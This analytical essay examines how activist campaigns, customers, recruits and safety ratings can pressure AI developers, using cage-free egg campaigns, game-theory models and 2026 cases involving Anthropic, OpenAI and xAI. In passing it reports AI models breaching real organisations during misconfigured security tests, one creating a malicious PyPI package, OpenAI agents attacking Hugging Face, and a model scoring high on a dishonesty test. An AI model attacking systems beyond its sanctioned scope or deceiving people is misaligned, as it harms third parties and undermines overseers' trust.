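Farm animal welfare groups have used this approach on a larger scale than anyone else. Their best-known demand is that food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) reports that more than 3,400 companies have promised to do so. The article summarises a history by Shane Hamilton of the University of York, which Coefficient Giving commissioned when it was called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has also funded many such campaigns, so it has an interest in their success.

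The pledges spread quickly among competitors. In September 2015, McDonald's promised to switch to cage-free eggs in its United States and Canadian restaurants within ten years. Several other restaurant chains made similar promises over the following months, and Walmart did so in April 2016. Campaigners could then tell each remaining company that its rivals had already agreed. A company that expected its rivals to face the same demand also had less reason to worry that higher egg costs would put it at a disadvantage.

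The four biggest American food retailers increased their share of the market from 13% in 1990 to 33% in recent years, so a pledge from one of them could affect a very large number of hens.

The share of hens kept without cages has risen from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe. Coefficient Giving credits the campaigns with much of this increase, though several American states have also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Coefficient Giving doesn't say what proportion of pledges companies have kept. McDonald's announced in early 2024 that it had finished switching to cage-free eggs in the United States, ahead of schedule, but other companies didn't keep their pledges, and campaign groups responded with public tools for tracking them. More than half of American hens are still in cages, so the number of pledges is a poor measure of how much conditions on farms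 have changed.

Three features of these campaigns could help people who want to influence AI developers. The demand was precise, since a company either buys eggs from caged hens or doesn't. Many pledges had a deadline, so outsiders knew when to check. Campaigners also coordinated what they asked for. The Open Wing Alliance, founded in 2016, had 96 member groups covering 68 countries by mid-2025. Groups working on chickens raised for meat agreed on a single standard, the Better Chicken Commitment. A company that meets a shared standard can be more confident that another group won't immediately ask for something else.

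AI campaigners have no equivalent standard. Some want developers to publish better safety frameworks, while others want them to stop building more powerful models, and a company can't satisfy both groups with the same concession. It's also unclear who could certify compliance. METR is an obvious candidate, but Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) argues that it is too close to Anthropic to be independent. The article is openly hostile and METR rejects the charge, but some of the connections it lists are relevant. Paul Christiano, who led the organisation that METR grew out of, once worked with Amodei and held an early position on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A certifier needs the trust of people who don't already share its views, so such ties can limit its usefulness even if its work is sound.

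Because there are few frontier developers, each pledge covers a large part of the industry, but campaigners can't build momentum by first collecting hundreds of easy pledges. An egg buyer also knows roughly what a switch will cost, while a developer that delays a model may fear falling behind its competitors.

Public pressure can also work on companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Animal welfare groups have won many pledges from catering companies, which depend on large contracts with universities and hospitals. Losing one such contract can hurt a company more than losing thousands of individual consumers.

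### Campaigns against AI companies

Tyler Johnston had worked on cage-free campaigns before he founded The Midas Project, a non-profit that uses public pressure to improve AI companies' self-governance. In June 2024 the group launched its first major campaign, against Cognition, a start-up that makes autonomous coding agents. The Midas Project said Cognition had told the public virtually nothing about whether or how it would test for misuse, and asked the company to publish a safety policy based on such tests.

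The campaign's demand was clear, rivals had already met it, and Cognition was small, which made it an easier opponent than OpenAI or Google. But its customers were mostly software teams and few members of the public had heard of it, so the campaign had little leverage over it. It is unclear whether Cognition changed anything as a result.

The group then turned to promises that companies had already made. Companies can't easily dispute a standard they chose themselves. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept them.

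But companies can reinterpret even a promise that looks precise. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule in xAI's safety framework against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. A good demand therefore has to specify which models it covers, and even then a company may aim to meet the threshold rather than make its models more honest.

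PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, documented a similar dispute with Google. Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 2025, almost a month after releasing the model to the public, and the report didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added that "third party external testers" had been involved, but it didn't name them then or in further reports published by June. PauseAI called this a violation of the spirit of Google's commitments. Google may have added the statement in response to criticism, but outsiders couldn't check it.

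Large companies can also make campaigning harder. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston in autumn 2025 as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. According to Johnston, OpenAI asked for all the Midas Project's messages about OpenAI's restructuring and for what the group had said to former employees, congressional offices and potential investors. At least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the timing of the Midas Project's founding raised questions about transparency. Johnston replied that the group had never taken money from Musk.

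Whatever OpenAI intended, Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover the group after news of the subpoena spread. Being refused insurance may deter a group more effectively than the methods tried by the timber company Boise Cascade, which included writing to the Rainforest Action Network's major donors and complaining to the tax authorities about its charitable status. Baron and Diermeier say those actions did not improve the company's position.

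So far, the Midas Project has more clearly succeeded in exposing broken promises than in winning major concessions. The public might support larger demands. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance, even after a sharp rise in the autumn of 2026. People who agree with a campaign may not switch products to support it if they care more about other issues.

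### Whether to attack a half-measure

Campaigners often face a company that has taken a useful but insufficient step. Johnston considered this problem before he founded the Midas Project, when the campaign group Control AI ran advertisements against responsible scaling policies. The advertisements quoted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston's *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* argued that such advertisements could discourage executives from talking about the danger and companies from publishing imperfect policies, and could also shift scrutiny towards the companies that admit the risk and away from those that don't.

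He contrasted this with how the group Mercy for Animals publicly praised the fast-food chain Popeyes for promising better conditions for chickens. Its campaigners probably didn't think that one promise had ended animal abuse at Popeyes, but their praise showed other chains that a company could get credit for moving ahead of its competitors.

Some arithmetic helps to show when criticism has the effect Johnston feared. Suppose publishing a safety policy costs a company 2.

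| What campaigners do | Result if it publishes a weak policy | Result if it publishes nothing | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose 3 on companies without a policy | −2 | −3 | Yes |
| Impose 3 on every company | −5 | −3 | No |
| Impose 3 on companies with a weak policy | −5 | 0 | No |
| Impose 3 for a weak policy and 6 for none | −5 | −6 | Yes |

Campaigners can criticise weak policies without discouraging companies from adopting them, provided they are harder on companies that have none. The extra penalty for having no policy has to exceed the cost of adopting a weak one. This is difficult in practice because critics have much less to work with when a company publishes nothing than when it publishes a policy they can quote.

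Several people disagreed with Johnston in the discussion that followed. One argued that if a company's leaders believe their company may cause a catastrophe, the public deserves to know, and may reasonably ask why they are building the technology at all. Another thought there was almost no risk that executives would fall silent, because they would lose their influence over the debate if they did. That prediction has held up fairly well, since Amodei and Altman were still publicly warning about AI in 2026, though they may have had reasons to do so that outweighed any criticism.

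The most fundamental reply concerned Johnston's comparison with a repeated game, in which a player should cooperate with an opponent that cooperates. One participant said that, in Control AI's view, the companies were already defecting by building ever more powerful systems they knew to be dangerous. On this view, a scaling policy isn't cooperation, since it sets conditions for continuing the work campaigners want stopped.

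If that is right, Control AI has no reason to reward the policy. But it still needs to tell companies what they could do to end the attacks, and an advertisement against a safety policy doesn't make that clear. The disagreement also depends on whether weak policies lead to stronger rules or replace them. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) finds that the possibility of self-regulation helps activists when there is no public regulator but hurts them when there is one, because the company regulates itself to pre-empt the law. Safety frameworks have so far made legislation easier to write, which supports Johnston's side, but a campaigner who expects companies to use them against stricter laws has a coherent reason to attack them.

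### The radical flank effect

Another of Johnston's critics appealed to the radical flank effect, in which moderate activists benefit from the presence of radical ones. Companies may concede more to moderates to avoid the radicals, and moderates may seem more reasonable by comparison.

Johnston accepted that extreme action on an issue can make small reforms easier to win, but he saw no reason to think that attacking a particular reform makes it more likely. He recalled that activists who called cage-free eggs a scam reinforced the belief that going cage-free was meaningless, although by his account it cut hens' hours of suffering by nearly half. The critic withdrew the objection.

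*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) supports this distinction with a theoretical model of confrontational activists, who threaten companies, and cooperative ones, who work with them. A stronger threat makes companies compete harder to work with the cooperative group, so that group has a reason to help pay for the confrontational group's campaign. When campaigns occur, confrontational groups face companies that care only about profit, while cooperative groups work with more responsible ones.

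Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, developed a version in which two companies each offer concessions to a cooperative group. The group works with one of them, and the confrontational group attacks the other. If neither company is favoured, each offers concessions worth up to

endorsement + harm avoided.

If an endorsement is worth 2 and the threatened harm is 6, each company would offer 8. But if the radicals attacked the chosen company just as hard, working with the moderates would no longer protect it, and it would offer only 2. So radicals increase what moderates can win by attacking companies that refuse to deal with the moderates, but they undo that advantage if they attack the deal itself.

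Baron and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which participants played activists and advertising technology companies in a dispute over internet privacy. Companies offered more when the threatened harm was greater, as the first version of the radical flank effect predicts. Participants' perceptions of the other players had little effect on these offers, so the experiment did not support the idea that moderates gain by seeming more reasonable.

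Both kinds of activist also favoured the company that already had a basic privacy policy, so even a limited policy gave some protection, at least in the experiment. The cooperative activist was more likely to choose that company even though it offered less than its rival.

Baron and colleagues designed the experiment to measure their model's assumptions and say explicitly that it doesn't test the theory. The rules also shielded the chosen company from attack, so participants couldn't do what Control AI did. Baron and colleagues note that researchers have studied the radical flank effect mostly in campaigns against governments and less in campaigns against companies. A direct test in the field would compare companies that had taken similar steps, only some of which radicals then attacked, to see which went further.

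### When to reward and when to punish

Han and colleagues compared rewards with punishments in their model of an AI race. A safe company can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. It can also reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff to speed it up. Either choice slows the company that makes it. The table gives the results when the prize is large and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development.

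| Risk of disaster from unsafe development | Without incentives | With punishment | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safety still prevails | Safety still prevails |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe, to the companies' own cost | Less unsafe development, even if punishing is fairly inefficient | Less unsafe development, but only if rewards are efficient |
| Below 33% | Unsafe, to the companies' benefit | Very efficient punishment slows useful work | Useful work continues |

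A reward has to speed up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. Suppose it adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's. Companies that give rewards then tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds

1 − (1 + 3 − 1.5)/(3 × 1.5) = 44%.

If the gain and the cost are equal, the threshold stays at 78%.

Rewards also suffer from free riding. A safe company does best by accepting rewards and giving none, so companies that give them remain rare, even though those companies help safe development spread. When both rewards and punishment are available, punishment tends to prevail.

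Han and colleagues conclude that punishment is stronger when the risk is known to be high. When the risk is unknown, they conclude that rewards are safer, because rewards don't hold back useful work if the risk turns out to be low. By "useful" they mean profitable for the companies as a group. If harm to the public is also counted, a sanction could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

Its punishments also slow a company's development directly, which bad publicity may not do, and its rewards speed it up. A campaigner who thinks frontier AI is already moving too fast would want to reward companies another way, and could start by leaving them alone once they have complied.

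### One demand in detail

Some developers let their staff use a new model widely before outsiders have finished testing it. OpenAI has disclosed this, and others may do the same without disclosing it. A campaign against this practice could make one developer the following offer, with terms invented for illustration.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Demand | An outside evaluator finishes an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities before more than 100 employees, or AI agents working for anyone outside that group, can use a new frontier model |
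| What is observed | The date the tests ended and the date wider access began |
| Who observes it | An evaluator with no other business with the company, which can read its access records and publishes both dates within 30 days |
| Deadline | Written acceptance by January 31, 2027, covering every new frontier model from April 1 |
| If the company complies | The campaigner publicly confirms it, tells the company's main business customers, and makes no further demand about internal testing for a year |
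| If the company refuses | On February 1 the campaigner asks 20 of those customers to make the tests a condition of renewing their contracts, and withdraws the request as soon as the company accepts |
| If it accepts and breaks its word | The evaluator's dates reveal the breach, and the campaigner makes the same request to customers |

The limit of 100 employees leaves room for the people who build and test the model. Including AI agents matters because a small team could otherwise deploy the model across the whole company. Covering every frontier model prevents the kind of exception xAI made for its coding model. The evaluator also needs a time limit, or it could delay a model indefinitely. If the evaluator hasn't finished within three weeks, the company could go ahead, provided it says publicly that the tests are incomplete.

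Suppose a three-week delay costs the company 5 and public credit for accepting is worth 2. The 20 contracts bring in a profit of 40, and the company sees a 10% chance of losing them all if it refuses. Refusing costs 4 on average, while accepting costs a net 3, so it accepts. If it thinks the chance is only 5%, refusing costs 2 on average, so it refuses. The campaigner should therefore find several customers willing to act before announcing anything.

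It would also help if a competitor had already accepted the same delay, because the company would then lose less ground by waiting. Its loss from the delay might fall from 5 to 3. Accepting would then leave it 1 worse off overall, and even the weaker threat would be enough. This is a reason to begin with the developer most likely to agree and then take the same terms to the others.

The demand doesn't require the company to do anything if the tests find something dangerous, so the company could meet every term and still give the model to its whole staff the next day. A campaigner who wanted to prevent that would also have to ask the company to commit to withholding the model until the problem was fixed. That could delay the model by far more than three weeks, and the threat of losing these 20 contracts might no longer be enough to persuade the company.

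## The risks of favouring some developers over others

Outsiders can reward a developer for meeting a single demand, or they can favour it more generally by buying from it, working for it and investing in it because they think it is more careful than its rivals. Favouring a careful developer gives the others a reason to improve, but it also gives that developer more money and influence, which could be a mistake if its own technology is dangerous.

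### The case for having a favourite

If customers and recruits treat all developers alike, a developer that spends more on safety bears the whole cost and gains no advantage over its rivals. Favouring that developer rewards its spending on safety. It may also take business from less careful developers, leaving them with less money for training models and less influence over lawmakers.

Amodei argued in an October 2026 reply to a critic that a company raises standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He has also said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right about that, safety work attracts customers by itself.

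This argument could justify almost any amount of growth by a company that considers itself careful, so outsiders need to ask how much the growth improves safety.

### How much a shift in market share is worth

Suppose developers A and B each have half the market, with a 2% chance that A causes a catastrophe and a 3% chance that B does. Weighted by market share, the average risk is 2.5%. If customers favour A until it has 70% of the market, the average falls to 2.3%. A tighter race that raised each company's risk by more than 0.2 percentage points would outweigh this gain.

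The table compares this average with the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe, assuming the two risks are independent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Risk weighted by market share | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have half the market each | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| A has 70%, and nothing else changes | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| A has 70%, and a tighter race adds 0.3 points to both risks | 2.6% | 5.5% |
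| A has 70%, and B cuts corners to catch up, raising its risk to 4% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| A has 70%, and B improves to win customers back, lowering its risk to 2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| B stops developing frontier models | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Weighting by market share makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice. It makes much less sense for misuse by terrorists, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, or for a model that escapes control inside a company before anyone buys it. The last column is a better guide to those risks, and moving customers from B to A does not by itself reduce them.

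The case for favouring A therefore depends mostly on how B responds. B might improve, but Fernández Domingos and Han found tentative signs in their experiment that players who had fallen behind took more risks.

### What the money buys

A favoured developer can spend its extra income on making AI more powerful. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, commits the company to around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as a business plan centred on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also concludes from it that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

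Someone who leaves Grok for Claude because of safety may still be helping to pay for Grok, because Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceXAI, the rival that makes Grok and has a much worse safety record. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which appears in the AI Safety Index as xAI, up to $120.5 billion. The bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That monthly bill is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

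However, customers may matter less to this spending than investors do. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A customer who switches developers also doesn't necessarily increase the industry's total spending, since the first developer would have bought chips with the money too. The objection is stronger against new investment, or against persuading people to pay for AI when they otherwise wouldn't.

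### Hearing "best" as "safe"

The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, a C+. Krishan (2026) began his report on the index, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, by saying that independent experts considered Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. He gave the grade further down, but readers who see only a headline or an advertisement could easily take "safest" to mean "safe".

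A company's good reputation can also make the whole industry's work seem more acceptable. The commentator Liron Shapira accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making AI safety look like a problem that developers can solve as they go. He argues that if even the people most worried about AI are building it, it seems fine for anybody to build it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Shapira made the charge in a debate with the YouTuber Rob Miles, who thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

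Buyers still need comparisons, because most of them will use some company's model whether or not any of the models is safe enough. Raters can reduce the risk that buyers mistake the top-ranked company for a safe enough one by always stating how far it falls short, for example by reporting "first of nine, with a C+" instead of just "first of nine".

### When praise covers a lapse

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterwards. Psychologists have found it in some experiments but not others, and it is unclear whether it applies to companies. But outsiders can produce a similar result when they overlook a company's lapses because they admire something else it did.

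On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Two days later Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and many people rallied to the company. Help Net Security's *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* (2026) argues that the refusal overshadowed the weakened promise.

Anthropic did not hide the change to its safety policy, and CNN reported it on February 25 in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026). Most of the praise for the refusal came after the new policy, so that praise can't have encouraged Anthropic to weaken it. This sequence is better evidence that outsiders forgive lapses than that praise causes them.

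Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic made the promise when it was worth around $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion, though it doesn't claim that the rise in value caused the change. A more valuable company has more to lose by pausing, but also more to lose from a damaged reputation.

Amodei's October reply shows how a company can set good deeds against bad ones. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, had listed nine things that in his view contradicted Anthropic's warnings about AI, including the weakened policy and the company's heavy spending on computing power. Amodei answered with a list of actions that had helped safety at a cost to the business. He wrote that they "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list, though he conceded that some of those items had been mistakes. Such actions are evidence about a company's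 motives, but they don't make any particular mistake less dangerous.

### Growth that outlasts the conduct

Outsiders can withdraw their praise from a company, but they can't undo the data centres it has built or the models it has trained. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that most of Anthropic's computing agreements are noncancelable. Spread over seven to ten years, the $450 billion in commitments averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion implies an annual rate of $67 billion, so Anthropic would struggle to pay if sales fell sharply. Delaying a model becomes more expensive as the company grows.

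New shareholders have little power to hold Anthropic to its promises because, as Mowshowitz explains, the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. That share also protects the founders from shareholders who want less caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warns that analysts could call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. The founders could ignore such criticism, so the company's caution depends heavily on whether they choose to.

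Customers can leave a developer more easily than investors can change it. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reported that start-up founders and software executives had begun turning to cheaper models. Their main complaint was that Anthropic was competing with its own customers, for example by releasing a design tool that rivalled those of its partner Figma. So a favoured developer can lose business, but its customers may leave for reasons unrelated to safety. They would punish a safety lapse only if enough of them noticed it and cared.

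### Ties between developers and their judges

People who assess a developer may hope for money or a job from it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the network of AI safety organisations and are "roughly its sole funder", and that this discourages those organisations from criticising the company. The centre gives no figures, and "sole funder" seems too strong, since Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI safety. But Anthropic's leaders could still have influence through funding, because the co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares and the company's stock market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Researchers who have received none of this money may still worry about losing a chance of it.

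On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its promises. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed it, although the institute's index ranks Anthropic first. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who graded the companies for that index, also signed.

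These positions are compatible, since a company can rank first and still be unsafe. Krueger's signature doesn't show that he graded Anthropic unfairly in July, but outsiders can't check whether he did, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

Anthropic's critics can also have ties to other AI companies. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the statement, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Another signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes the open-weight models whose risks Anthropic often stresses. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up. That makes a shared bias less likely, but it also means that they would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds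 that the statement concerns the company's behaviour and isn't a technical test of its models.

### Developers that expect no credit

Favouring one developer can discourage the others if customers and recruits reward only first place. In the 2026 index, Meta scored 1.32 and Anthropic 2.66, so Meta would have to more than double its score to overtake. Under those conditions, Meta would gain nothing by improving to 2.0, even though that could make a bigger difference to safety than another small improvement by Anthropic. The leader also has little reason to improve if no rival is close.

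A company that expects criticism whatever it does may also stop supplying information. xAI answered the institute's survey for an earlier edition but not for the latest one. Perhaps it saw nothing to gain, but it may instead have had unflattering answers or other priorities.

Chatterji and Toffel's study of environmental ratings is more encouraging, since companies with poor ratings later improved more than the others. Those companies could expect some benefit from improving even if they didn't become the best. Raters can offer AI developers the same benefit by publicising improvements as prominently as rankings, as long as they don't describe a company that has risen from an F to a D as safe.

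### Anthropic's record in 2026

Anthropic's conduct was mixed even within a single area, so outsiders who favour it for good conduct there may also be rewarding its lapses. The table combines claims from Amodei's list with criticisms by Calvin, the index's reviewers and others.

| Area | In Anthropic's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Refused terms that could have allowed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | Allows its models to help choose targets |
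| Dangerous models | Delayed the release of its Mythos model and strictly filters questions about biology | Dropped its unilateral promise to pause |
| Legislation | Supported California's SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular | Circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law |
| Security incidents | Publicly disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations | Set up the tests wrongly, and at first played down what the incidents showed about its models |

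The military entries help explain how a company can refuse the Pentagon's terms and still draw criticism for its military work. The Washington Post reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the system had been used. He said that even using it in the strike would not have broken the company's rules, because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the index, told Krishan that this is a weakness in the rules, which restrict types of use instead of outcomes.

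On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. Mythos 5, one of the Claude models, created a malicious package for PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. These details come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

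Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from the letter, according to Calvin. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems but doesn't fully explain why they attacked them. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, because outsiders would otherwise have had less reason to ask about the access or the attacks.

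Anthropic's growth doesn't show that customers were rewarding its better conduct. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and The New Republic reports a 1,300% increase in a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead over OpenAI and xAI mainly to an early focus on business customers. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from two clients.

Growth then slowed to 45% over the third quarter, and Anthropic did worse than OpenAI. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the two companies' models. The July disclosure does not clearly explain it, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that same month, so a customer worried about such incidents had no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI.

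### OpenAI and xAI by the same standard

OpenAI also has practices worth rewarding. The index ranked it first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The index's reviewers also credited OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary. But they criticised a rule that lets OpenAI's leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

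David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model, resigned in October. He said that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A business that chose OpenAI because of its testing would therefore be relying on reports whose lead writer no longer trusted the company's safety culture.

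All the objections to favouring Anthropic apply to OpenAI too. OpenAI spends heavily on computing power and can advertise first place in one category, and people who like its latest promise may forgive it a lapse. It also started with far more users than Anthropic, so the same percentage increase in customers gives it more money and influence.

The index's reviewers found no progress worth highlighting at xAI and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company therefore has little praise to misuse, but customers may also have little leverage over it. Anthropic's payments alone could soon bring SpaceXAI about $37 billion a year, so losing some of Grok's subscribers may hardly affect it. Anthropic could make some of its future purchases conditional on better safety practices, which would probably influence SpaceXAI more than any consumer boycott.

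### Working for the more careful developer

A researcher who joins a developer contributes scarce skills but may also gain some influence over it. In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued about whether taking such a job can be ethical. They were randomly assigned their sides, so their arguments don't necessarily reflect their views.

Ben argued that joining an AI company can be right if a person has a concrete plan for preventing a catastrophe, even if the plan has only a 10% chance of success. A person might also limit the damage from inside and resign publicly if the company did something unusually bad, or use a senior position to warn the public. He was more reluctant to defend joining just to keep worse people from having power.

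Lawrence accepted that such cases could exist but thought they were very rare. He guessed that fewer than ten people met Ben's conditions, out of thousands who had cited safety as a reason for joining a developer. He argued that pay and friendships make it hard to judge an employer clearly, and that safety research inside a company tends to drift towards whatever is commercially useful.

As a safeguard, Ben suggested that a recruit publish the conditions under which they would quit and appoint three outsiders to review the job every quarter. The recruit would resign if two of the three told them to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that companies would hire those who did. But the idea is easy to test, and a company's reaction would be informative.

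A commenter on the debate made the strongest argument for joining the most safety-minded group, which is that a less careful group may take the lead if careful people refuse to help. The commenter compared this to the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, but admitted that Germany turned out to be nowhere close. People can sincerely but wrongly believe that they are in a close race, and their work may then speed the race up.

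Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build dangerous AI on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Supporters of a developer could therefore ask what it does with its political influence.

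Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise its leaked draft bill. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard wasn't nearly strong enough.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard AI safety is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is a great company if competence and good intentions can solve the problem. If the problem is much harder than that, helping the most careful developer may not be enough.

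### Rewarding conduct instead of companies

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by rewarding specific acts. A customer could praise Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI's outside testing and Meta's more detailed safety framework without endorsing any of the three companies. This gives low-ranked developers something to gain and makes people less likely to overlook a lapse because of one good act. But a company can choose easy acts and neglect difficult ones. Mowshowitz argues that anyone determined to get round a set of rules can find a way, so rules aren't enough without a strong safety culture. Outsiders therefore also need evidence about the company as a whole, such as what departing staff say.

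A minimum standard would stop a company from earning praise just for being better than bad rivals. If a buyer required at least a C in every domain of the AI Safety Index, none of the nine companies would qualify, because none got a C or higher for existential safety. That result is informative, but a buyer who needs a model would have to ignore the rule. A buyer could instead set minimums that at least one developer can already meet, announce when those minimums will rise, and choose among the companies that pass. For the most serious risks, only a government could enforce a minimum that every developer currently fails.

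Public credit for a safe practice should also expire unless someone confirms that the practice continues. Suppose the practice costs a company 1 a year and the credit is worth 2 a year. If the credit lasts regardless, over five years the company gains 5 by keeping the practice and 10 by dropping it at once. If unconfirmed credit ends after a year, dropping the practice is worth only 2, while keeping it is still worth 5. Customers could apply this by reviewing their reasons for choosing a supplier at each contract renewal. Investors can't easily do the same for money they have already provided, so they should set their conditions before they invest.

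Raters could immediately, and with little effort, have each reviewer disclose any shares, grants, recent jobs and public campaigns that concern the companies they grade. Disclosure wouldn't remove bias, but excluding everyone with a connection could leave too few experts. A panel whose members have ties to different companies, and to their critics, would be more practical. Publishing each reviewer's grades alongside their ties would let readers see whether the result depends on one person. However, reviewers might then grade more cautiously for fear of offending a future employer or funder. To avoid this, a rater could publish the grades without names and state only how the result would change if it left out reviewers with ties to each company.
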